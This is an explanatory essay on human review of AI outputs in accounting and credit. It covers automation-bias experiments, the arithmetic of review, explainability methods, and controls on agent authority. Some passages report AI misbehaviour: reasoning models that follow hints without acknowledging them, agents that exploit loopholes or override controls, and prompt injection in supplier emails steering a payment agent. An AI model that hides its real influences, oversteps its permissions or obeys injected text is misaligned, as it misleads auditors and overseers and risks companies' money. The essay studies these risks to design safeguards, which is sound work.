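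Reviewers do not always defer to automated tools. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, lay people predicting whether offenders would be arrested again did not anchor on the tool's predictions. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors in a screening score. It is therefore hard to predict how a reviewer will use a particular tool without testing them with it.

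### Lay people with a risk score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One group of 1,156 estimated how likely defendants were to be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court. Another group of 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each person judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew.

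The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. They scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.75.

| What participants saw | Average score, defendants | Average score, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
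| The algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The algorithm's prediction, after making their own | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm's prediction, then the real outcome of each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *The algorithm alone* | *0.803* | *0.823* |

The algorithm's prediction generally helped people, but they would have done better still by copying it. They also could not tell when to trust it. The five conditions with an algorithm and the two kinds of case made ten combinations. In one of them, participants relied more on the algorithm where it was more accurate. In three they relied on it less where it was more accurate, and in the other six there was no clear relationship between reliance and accuracy.

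Telling participants how each case turned out lowered their scores. Each outcome was a yes or a no, so many started giving answers close to 0 or 100 per cent and followed the algorithm less. A manager who hears about individual mistakes but never about the error rate could overreact in much the same way.

Participants also used the score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm rated the risk higher than people did on their own, participants who saw only its prediction moved about halfway towards it for black defendants, but only about an eighth of the way for white defendants. A company that adds a reviewer to make dismissals fairer should therefore check whether the reviewer actually makes them fairer.

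The participants were weak forecasters, so the experiment provides limited evidence about professionals. About 32 per cent of the defendants were arrested again or failed to appear, so someone who answered 30 per cent for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, the same as the best group. An experienced loan officer might do better, but might also be more confident when wrong.

A score can also change what people pay attention to. Green cites several studies as evidence that risk scores lead people to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, including an experiment in which 2,140 lay people simulated high-stakes government decisions (Green and Chen, 2020). By analogy, a manager who sees a fraud score first may concentrate on whether the supplier is honest and forget to ask whether the seals arrived.

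### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills.

In one experiment, recruiters were randomly given an algorithm that was 100, 85 or 75 per cent accurate, or no algorithm. They knew how accurate their algorithm was, practised with it on eight applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Recruiters with the 85 per cent algorithm were less accurate than those with the 75 per cent one. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The result came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker algorithm's advice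 but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the algorithm was good.

Dell'Acqua explains the lack of effort with a model in which the reviewer can either accept the machine's answer or make the effort to find the right one. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, and checking always gives the right answer but takes effort she values at 0.05. If the algorithm has a 10 per cent chance of error, she checks and makes no mistakes. If a better algorithm has a 4 per cent chance of error, checking gains her only 0.04 on average, so she accepts the answer. She is then wrong 4 per cent of the time, which is worse than with the less accurate algorithm. Putting the warehouse's record one click away would make checking easier and might lead her to check again.

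People have sometimes exaggerated the finding. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or no AI. In his own summary, Dell'Acqua claims only that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with low-quality AI.

The explanation is also incomplete. A recruiter who stopped paying attention and always followed the better algorithm would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. If the recruiters who had that algorithm scored lower, they made the results worse by overruling it, and the employer should consider reducing human involvement before it considers a worse algorithm. Otherwise, the recruiters with the weaker algorithm must have improved on it by more than ten percentage points.

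The HBS AI Institute has since presented the experiment as relevant to AI agents. However, Dell'Acqua's algorithms, which software engineers had written for an earlier study, predicted only mathematical ability. The experiment does not show how recruiters would behave with a current model that also writes a persuasive reason for each recommendation.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

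| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

To decide whether anyone should review a model's output, a company needs to compare clerks who use the model with the model on its own. Comparing those clerks with clerks who don't use the model will usually give an encouraging result, like the one in the first row, but it doesn't show whether they do better than the model alone. If the model reads delivery notes better than the clerks do, the last row suggests that letting them overrule it could make the readings worse.

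One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. When it was to classify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

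The results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks may not resemble ordinary office work. Most were decisions between fixed options, where people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.27). Approving an invoice is also a decision, so this result is more relevant to it than the one for creative tasks, where the average was positive (+0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

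All of these experiments predate today's models. Since models have improved much faster than people, cases where the AI does better alone have probably become more common. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among accountants who review invoices.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A company can find out whether its reviewer helps by measuring how many of the model's errors she corrects and how often she changes correct outputs. Automation bias leads her to correct fewer errors, and algorithm aversion leads her to change more correct outputs.

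Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 2 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the errors but wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct outputs.

| | Model wrong 2% of the time | Model wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 200 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she misses | 100 | 10 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 98 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 198 | about 110 |

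When the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the company pays for 10,000 reviews and ends up with two fewer errors. If a new version is wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time and the reviewer works the same way, there are more than five times as many errors after her review as the model made.

To derive the general condition, let e be the model's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs she spoils. The error rate after review is

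e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if this is less than e, which means that ec must be greater than (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives

e > f / (c + f)

With c at 50 per cent and f at 1 per cent, review helps only if the model's error rate exceeds 1.96 per cent, so it made almost no difference at 2 per cent. With the better model, even a reviewer who corrected all 20 errors would spoil about 100 correct outputs, so review would still add errors. If she corrects only half of the errors, review adds errors when she spoils more than one correct output in a thousand.

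More than half of the reviewer's changes must be right for review to reduce errors. In the first case, 100 of her 198 changes are right, and in the second, only 10 of about 110 are. A company that logs overrides can estimate this share by checking some of them against the original documents.

The second column of the table probably overstates how effective the reviewer would be. It assumes that she still catches half of the errors after they become ten times rarer. If she opens 400 invoices in an afternoon, she will come across about eight errors at the old rate and fewer than one at the new rate. After a few weeks of seeing so few errors, she may well look less carefully.

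### Counting dollars instead of errors

Some errors cost far more than others, and this can reverse the conclusion. Let A be the average loss that the company avoids when the reviewer corrects an error, B the average loss when she spoils a correct output, and k the cost of one review. Review is worth paying for if

ecA − (1 − e)fB > k

Suppose an uncorrected overpayment costs the manufacturer $300 on average, while a wrong change costs $15 because it only leads to a phone call and a slightly late payment. A review still costs $2.

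When the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the reviewer saves $30,000 by correcting errors and loses $1,470 by spoiling correct outputs. After $20,000 in wages, the company is $8,530 better off, though the number of errors has hardly changed. When the model is wrong 0.2 per cent of the time, she saves $3,000 and loses about $1,500, so the company loses about $18,500 after wages. With these numbers, reviewing every output pays only if the error rate is above about 1.4 per cent.

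Averages can obscure a rare but very large loss. Suppose one of the 20 remaining errors is a false change of bank details that would send $200,000 to a thief. A reviewer with an even chance of stopping it would save $100,000 on average, five times the cost of reviewing everything. It would cost less to review only changes of bank details and spend much longer on each.

The company can also limit the damage a reviewer does by letting her stop a payment but not edit it. Most of her mistakes will then cause delays, whereas entering one wrong account number could cost as much as a fraud.

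### How to make review stronger

Defenders of review can reply that many of the experiments tested a poor form of review. In the loan task, participants saw the same seven facts that the algorithm used, so they could add only their own opinion about an unknown outcome. A manager who checks an invoice against the warehouse's record has evidence that the model lacked, about something that has already happened. The loan experiment is therefore better evidence against approving invoices from a summary screen than against corroboration. But an independent record helps only if the manager uses it, and people can follow wrong automated advice even when the contrary evidence is in view.

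Asking the reviewer to commit to an answer before she sees the model's has the most direct experimental support. Green and Chen's participants scored highest when they did this. Even their initial answers were better than those of people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because they had learned from its predictions on earlier cases. The racial gap in how far the score moved their answers was also about four-fifths smaller than when participants were simply shown the score. But accuracy improved by only 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations over simply showing the score, and these participants still did worse than the algorithm alone.

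In accounts payable, the clerk would type the quantity from the scan before the screen showed the model's reading, and a program would compare the two. This takes as long as doing the work without a model, so the manufacturer might reserve it for large invoices and a random sample of the others.

A company can also seed the review queue with outputs it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100 seeded errors, her real catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent, provided the seeds resemble the model's own mistakes. Reading 180 seals as 20,000 would be a poor seed because anybody would notice it. The company also has to make sure it never pays a seeded invoice.

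Planting errors is a good way to measure a reviewer's performance, but it is less certain to improve it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked harder when their algorithm made more mistakes, so a reviewer who regularly meets planted errors might stay more alert. But he did not plant errors, and his recruiters knew their algorithm's true accuracy. A reviewer who knows that most of the errors she finds are fake might take real ones less seriously.

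The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is weaker. Reviewers need enough time to open the documents, but they may not use it. Dell'Acqua hired his recruiters for an hour, which gave them about 80 seconds per application, and those with the better algorithm spent less time on each application than those with the weaker one.

The fourth measure is to sample the reviewer's agreements as well as her overrides. Overrides are easy to spot, but a model error that she missed looks the same as a correct approval. When the model in the example is wrong 2 per cent of the time, she approves 9,802 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. If a second person redid 300 of these from the original documents, he would find about three errors. With the better model, a sample of 300 agreements would probably contain no errors, but about 27 of every 30 overrides would be mistakes. Sampling only agreements or only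 overrides could therefore mislead the company.

Mondaq recommends random samples that bypass the normal queue, so that reviewers cannot predict which outputs will be checked. It also suggests auditing for cases where an agent got the right answer for the wrong reason, and it dismisses memos telling people to review carefully as "theater". The commentary cites no trial showing that these measures work. The case for sampling decisions where reviewers agreed with the system rests mostly on arithmetic, which shows that sampling measures missed errors but not that it makes reviewers more careful.

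Defenders of human review might do better to change what they ask people to do. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this could easily be chance. The manufacturer could let the model read clean, printed notes and have a clerk read the smudged and handwritten ones from the start, since she may well be better at those than the model.

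### Testing the reviewer before relying on her

Green wants governments to supervise algorithms through institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify both the algorithm and the human review before using them. The agency would first write a report that considers whether the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision requires, and how trustworthy the algorithm is given the stakes.

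| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it also has to show that they do so successfully. Green suggests testing this with lay people first, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how the professionals work with the algorithm, including how often and in which cases they override it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could start. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments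 to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government, because several of the 41 documents cover companies. The research on automation bias probably carries over best, since working for a company does not make a clerk more attentive. His concern for individual rights matters less when a system processes a supplier's invoice, but it applies fully when a company uses a model to decide whom to dismiss. Companies have no real equivalent of democratic approval. The audit committee could demand the same report, but it represents shareholders, not the employees or suppliers whom the system might harm.

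A manufacturer can test its reviewer more easily than a court can test a judge, because someone can nearly always find out how many seals arrived, whereas nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released. Reading a delivery note also requires little discretion. Under Green's table, software would do most or all of this task if the model is trustworthy, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

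Companies also have auditors, who already test review controls, which provides some of the independent scrutiny that Green wants. But looking only at results can mislead them. If the model is wrong on 0.2 per cent of invoices, a manager who approves everything without looking has about a 95 per cent chance of being right on all 25 invoices in an auditor's random sample. Planting 25 errors in her queue would reveal the problem, because she would approve them all.

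## Whether reliance requires an explanation

A company can plant errors in a reviewer's queue and count how many she catches without knowing how she catches them. Some people in finance would judge a model the same way, by its tested results. Others hold that a control is indefensible if nobody can inspect its logic. They object in particular to opaque models, where the people who depend on the model cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

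Suppose a self-employed plumber asks to buy $12,000 of pumps from the manufacturer and pay in 60 days. A learned model estimates a 31 per cent chance that he won't pay. The company refuses credit when the estimate is above 25 per cent, so it turns him down, and he complains.

FEI proposes that companies test outcomes to evaluate a control they cannot fully audit, and to defend that evaluation to an external auditor. SEC staff seem to want more than outcome testing. According to KPMG's *AI's transformative role in financial reporting* (2025), Anita Doutt of the SEC's accounting office told a conference that explainability and audit trails are important for validating outputs.

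The best argument for inspecting how a model works is that a test covers only the circumstances in which someone ran it. A company's credit model might have learned that one salesman's customers nearly always pay. They pay because he visits them when they are late. The model would pass every test on past orders, but when he retired, its predictions would fail, and the company would find out only when the money didn't arrive. Anyone who could see how much weight the model gave to his name could have warned the company before he retired.

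The best argument for testing outcomes is that companies have long relied on people whose reasoning they could not inspect. A credit manager might say she refused a customer because he seemed rushed, without knowing whether that was the real reason. Her company trusts her because the customers she approves pay. A model is easier to test than she is, since the company can run it on 10,000 old applications in an afternoon and change one fact at a time to see whether the decision changes.

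The PCAOB's staff expect more from a manager's review than a good track record. The manager has to state criteria that someone else could apply, though she doesn't have to describe what happens in her brain. The treatment of human judgement is therefore a precedent for requiring some explanation of automated decisions, though not necessarily an account of a model's inner workings.

### Four things people call an explanation

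Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for four things:

- **A record of what happened.** For the plumber, this is the data in his application, the model version, the 31 per cent estimate, the 25 per cent limit and the name of anyone who approved the refusal.
- **The reason for one output.** His debts are high for his income, and his business is only 14 months old.
- **An account of how the model works in general.** It relies mostly on debts and late payments, and its training data included few young businesses.
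- **A justification under a rule or policy.** The company's credit policy allows it to refuse customers above the limit.

A company can know the true reason for an automated decision without having a justification for it. If a model refused a plumber because of his postcode, the postcode would be the true reason, but it might not justify the refusal.

The credit manager who reviews a refused applicant's complaint needs the reason for the refusal, so that she can check the debt figure against his accounts, and the policy, so that she knows whether she may make an exception. A director needs a general account of the model, especially where it is likely to fail and how the company would notice, rather than the reasons behind a single refusal.

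The external auditor may not care about the plumber either, since a sale that never happened doesn't appear in the accounts. But if the company uses the same scores to estimate how much of its customers' debts it will never collect, the auditor needs a record complete enough to repeat the calculation, a justification for the estimate under the accounting rules, and evidence that the scores are accurate. That evidence could come from test results or from understanding the model.

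A plumber who is refused credit needs to know the reason, preferably one he can act on. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) cites two American laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, that set requirements for telling applicants the reasons for certain credit decisions. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an explanation can describe the decision rules accurately and still give a person no way to change the result. Suppose the company refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income and anyone who has traded for less than two years. If the plumber fails both rules but his refusal letter mentions only the debts, he might pay them off, apply again and be refused again.

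Testing outcomes can largely replace the general account, but not the record, the justification or the reason for a single output. The plumber can't learn from an error rate why the company refused him or whether its policy allowed the refusal. A company can supply the record and the justification for even the most opaque model, because neither depends on how the model works inside, but the reason for a single output is harder to supply.

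### Explaining a model after the fact

Post-hoc methods estimate what influenced a model's output by changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes. The two best known are SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Suppose the model's estimate for applicants averages 10 per cent. When the software fills in the plumber's debts and averages over other applicants' values for everything else, the estimate is 22 per cent. With only the age of his business filled in, it is 16 per cent, and with both, it is 31 per cent. His debts add 12 points if the software fills them in first and 15 if it fills them in second, so SHAP assigns them the average, 13.5 points. The age of the business gets 7.5. The two figures add up to the 21-point difference between the average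 estimate and the plumber's.

For a model with n inputs, let v(S) be the average output when the software knows only the inputs in the set S. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weights give each possible order of filling in the inputs an equal say. With 17 inputs there are 131,072 possible sets, so the software usually estimates the result from a sample.

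LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the plumber's application and gets the model's estimate for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces those estimates, giving most importance to the copies most like his application. The weights in the sum serve as the explanation.

Both methods test the model on applicants who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. A dishonest developer can exploit this by making the model behave differently on such cases, so that the explanation doesn't show how the model treats real people. LIME alters the copies at random, so running it again can give a different explanation. Even a perfect SHAP value describes only the model, so it can show that debts raised the plumber's score but not that debts make plumbers default.

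Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared SHAP and LIME on a model they had trained with a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs, but the model had only 17 inputs, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The methods also ranked the inputs differently, and the correlation between their rankings (0.43) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

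In one study, researchers gave a small language model the four strongest factors for each applicant and told it to write two or three plain sentences about the risk. In one case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when the numbers in its instructions showed that they lowered it. A loan officer would probably have believed the explanation because it read well.

This is one case, from a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. It shows that such reversals happen but not how often. Income may be a common source of them, because it raised the estimated risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, as expected when some people earn more than average and others less. A language model that always describes income as lowering risk will be wrong about half the time. Pratama and Tseng conclude that companies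 must check the text after the model writes it. A program could do this for the plumber's letter by comparing the direction stated in each sentence with the sign of the matching SHAP value.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a stronger conclusion from the failures of post-hoc methods. As Pratama and Tseng summarise her position, high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by construction. If a simple explanation matched the model for every applicant, the company could use the explanation instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation would be wrong for some applicants, and the company may not know which ones.

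An interpretable credit model could be a short scorecard. It might give three points for a payment more than 30 days late, two for debts above half of income and two for trading less than two years, and refuse anyone with four or more points. The plumber scores four, and he can check the sum himself. He can also see that paying down his debts or waiting ten months would lower his score to two.

The usual objection to a scorecard is that it makes more mistakes. Pratama and Tseng describe the gap between the best credit models and a simple statistical formula as "material but not overwhelming", though too large for lenders to give up. But the last step in complexity can add little. Their own model, which combined five others, caught only six more of 1,422 defaults than a well-tuned random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, and cut the cost of errors by less than 2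 per cent. A random forest is also opaque, so this comparison does not show that a scorecard would do as well, but the manufacturer could build one in a few days and measure the difference in performance.

Rudin's argument is strongest where the company cannot observe whether the model was right. The manufacturer will never learn whether the plumber would have paid, because it didn't sell him the pumps. Outcome testing can measure how many approved customers default, but not how many refused ones would have paid. Nobody can write a scorecard for reading a smudged delivery note, but the lack of an explanation matters much less there, because anyone can compare the model's answer with the warehouse's record.

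### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

Language models will write out reasons for any answer, which seems to offer an easier solution. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. An explanation can be unfaithful even if it sounds sensible and the answer is right.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before they answer. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer after a written hint. He then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint, using Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and, for comparison, a keyword search backed by three other models.

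| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
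| *All written hints* | *69.7%* | *82.6%* |

When Claude judged faithfulness, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. The two methods disagree partly because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the working depended on him. A company that sees a "faithfulness rate" should therefore ask how it was measured.

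Claude found that models acknowledged two of the hints least often, and both resemble ordinary pressures at month end. A system that prepares accruals may see last month's entry, or an email in which the controller expects "about $240,000". If either influences its answer, its written reasons may well discuss delivery dates and contract terms without mentioning that influence. The resemblance is only suggestive, since Young used exam questions.

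Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers, using only keyword matching. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time and in their final answers about 28.6 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing because a short answer to an exam question leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a company that stores only the final answer loses much of the evidence about what influenced it.

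*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions whether tests with hints measure faithfulness, arguing from experiments on small models that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be a fair definition of faithfulness, but an auditor who wants to know whether the controller's email changed the accrual needs the reasoning to mention the email.

There is also more encouraging evidence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular employee would soon leave a company, and collected the models' explanations. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar employee who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score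 is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, it gains 9 of the 30 points possible, so the score is 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 per cent on 7,000 pairs of questions. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide.

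But some explanations led all five predicting models to make wrong predictions. This happened in about 7 per cent of cases for the leading models and up to 15 per cent for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the two groups swapped, it swerved into the men.

A company can test explanations the same way. If its letter gives the plumber's debts as the reason for refusal, it can halve them in a copy of his application and run the model again. The estimate should fall noticeably, even if he would still be refused for another reason. With a language model, the company should repeat the test several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a single run isn't definitive because answers vary, and adds that asking a model to explain its decision may change that decision.

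A language model's stated reasons are therefore more useful as leads to check than as evidence. If the explanation cites the warehouse's count of 180, a reviewer can check the warehouse record. She then relies on the record, so it matters much less whether the count actually determined the model's decision.

### Letting AI write the program

The early adopters KPMG describes avoid the problem by having AI write ordinary code, which people can inspect and test before using it. The code then runs without the AI.

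Suppose an accountant asks an AI tool to write a program that records what the company owes for goods it has received but suppliers have not yet invoiced. At month end, the program finds every delivery without an invoice and multiplies the quantity by the price on the order. For 180 seals at $40 each, it records $7,200.

This supplies most of what an opaque model lacks. The code shows in general how the control works, and anyone can trace the $7,200 to a delivery and a line of code. The stated reason is also the real one, because the accountant reads the same code that produces the number.

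The code can still be wrong. If the seals arrive on 31 December but the warehouse enters them on 2 January, a program that selects deliveries by date of entry will leave $7,200 out of the year's accounts. It will make the same mistake every year, and the faulty line will look reasonable. If the AI also writes the tests, they may contain the same mistake, and the program will pass them. The accountant should therefore write some test cases before she sees the code, including one for a delivery that arrives before the year end but is entered after it. She must also decide which date the accounting policy requires, because reading the code will show her only which date the program uses.

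KPMG gives no figures on how often AI-written programs contain such errors or how often reviewers find them. People who skim invoices will probably skim 400 lines of tidy code too. Writing programs has also become so easy that companies may lose track of them. KPMG reports that most finance departments have no reliable way to find all the AI in use, including workflows that employees build themselves. A program that someone has changed outside the company's change controls does not qualify as tested and unchanged. Some finance leaders still prefer older software robots for repetitive work because they find them cheaper and more predictable.

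AI-written code offers less assurance when the AI writes new code for each task. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, recommends in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that language models write code for calculations instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, which makes the arithmetic far more reliable. But if nobody reads the code before it runs, and the model writes different code next month, the company is still relying on a generative system rather than a fixed program.

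### What the FRC expects of auditors' own tools

Auditors have to answer the same questions about the AI they use themselves. The FRC's guidance on documenting that AI, *AI in audit* (June 2025), says that tools should be "appropriately explainable". How much explanation is appropriate depends on the use. The FRC judges explainability by how well people can understand a tool's behaviour, not its inner mechanics, and accepts approximate post-hoc explanations from methods such as SHAP and LIME.

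Its invented example shows why auditors might want explanations. A tool flags certain journal entries because their amounts are rare for entries with that description. The auditors find that the amounts are correct. Since they know why the tool flagged those entries, they realise that the unflagged entries with the same description could be the odd ones. They check these and find that someone recorded the wrong description on genuine transactions. With only a list of flagged entries, they would probably have stopped after checking the amounts.

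The FRC wants the audit firm to keep a central record of how the firm developed and tested a tool, why the firm trusts it and how the firm made it explainable. The file for each audit can be shorter, but should generally cover the tool's version, any data or prompts the team entered, why the tool suited this audit and how the team used the results. A team that checks every output against its cited sources may need to document less. The guidance isn't prescriptive, and the FRC warns that excessive paperwork takes time away from the audit.

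The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes how the six largest audit firms approved their automated tools in 2024. All six tested whether tools gave reliable outputs, but only two recorded a tool's limitations in their approval forms. The firms were still planning how to adapt the approval process for AI. None formally measured whether the tools improved audits, so the review provides evidence only about the firms' procedures.

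The 2026 guidance goes further towards accepting tested outcomes. The FRC says a firm may still use a component whose internal logic it cannot evaluate, though this may affect how much testing the component needs. In one example, a tool reads a client's sales contracts and picks the risky ones for auditors to test. A language model looks for warning signs such as refund clauses, and an ordinary program adds them up into a score. Nobody reviews the classification contract by contract, but the auditor can see which signs led to each selection. In the other example, a tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes because the fictional firm in the example doubts that current models are consistent enough.

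The guidance also suggests that a tool could show its chain of thought, the working that led to its output, to stop auditors from misinterpreting the result. Young's findings are a reason to be careful with this. The FRC suggests including references to the information the tool considered, which are probably more useful because the auditor can look them up.

The FRC developed the guidance with eight audit firms. Its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as a record of good practice, not a response to known deficiencies. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, writes that the FRC plans to review how the eight largest UK firms use generative AI. The review could test whether the explanations in audit files help anyone find errors.

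## How authority is limited when software acts

Explanations are useful when someone can read them before anything depends on the output. An AI agent that pays suppliers may send the money before anyone has read its explanation, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent is allowed to do.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has drafted 20,000 payments, and an accountant has checked them all and found no errors. This is good evidence that the next draft will be right, but it doesn't entitle the agent to send the money. Only someone with the right to spend the company's money can authorise a payment, so even a clerk who has made no mistakes in ten years can't approve a $500,000 transfer without that right.

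The company has practical reasons for this rule. An invoice can be correct even though the company should not pay it today. The finance manager may be withholding $48,000 for a conveyor that arrived on time but doesn't run, or the treasurer may need the cash for Friday's wages. Neither fact appears in the order, the receiving record or the invoice. Greater accuracy also only makes the agent's mistakes less frequent, while its permissions determine how much a mistake can cost. Someone can correct a wrong account number in a draft payment, but the company may be unable to recover the money if the agent has already sent it.

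A good record is a sensible reason to give an agent more authority, but a person still has to make that decision.

### Access and authority

Access is what a system lets an account do, and authority is what the company has allowed the holder of that account to do. The two often differ for employees. A treasury clerk's bank login might let her transfer $1 million even though company policy limits her to $10,000. The company tolerates the gap because she knows the policy, understands the reason for it and would lose her job if she ignored it.

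Companies have less reason to tolerate a gap between access and authority when the user is an agent. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that agents focused on completing a task may exploit loopholes or override controls. A prompt injection in a supplier's email could also steer an agent towards any action its account permits. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, therefore advise companies to distinguish access from authority and to back up written instructions with technical safeguards. For a payment agent, the safest approach is to remove any access that exceeds its authority.

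*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warns that AI agents may act beyond the authority a user gave them or meant to give them.

An ordinary review of user accounts doesn't show what an agent can do through its tools, according to *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) by Uniqus Consultech, a consulting firm that advises companies on controls for agents. The manufacturer's agent might have no right to edit the supplier file but be able to submit a form on the supplier website, which updates the file overnight. The agent could then change a supplier's bank details even though the review showed no access to them.

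### Extending the schedule of approval limits

Most companies already have a schedule showing who may approve how much. To add an agent, the company has to separate preparing a payment, approving it and sending it, because each step carries a different risk. The manufacturer's schedule might look like this:

| | Prepare a payment | Approve it | Send it to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts payable clerk | Yes | No | No |
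| Finance manager | No | Up to $50,000 | No |
| Chief financial officer | No | Any amount | No |
| Treasury clerk | No | No | Once approved |
| AI agent | For suppliers already on file | Under $10,000, if the invoice match passes | Once approved |

The last row lets one account take a payment through all three steps, which an auditor would object to if the account belonged to a clerk. The company can defend this arrangement only if the payments are checked by something the agent cannot change, in this case the fixed-rule invoice match. In effect, the chief financial officer has approved small, matched payments in advance, and the agent carries out her decision.

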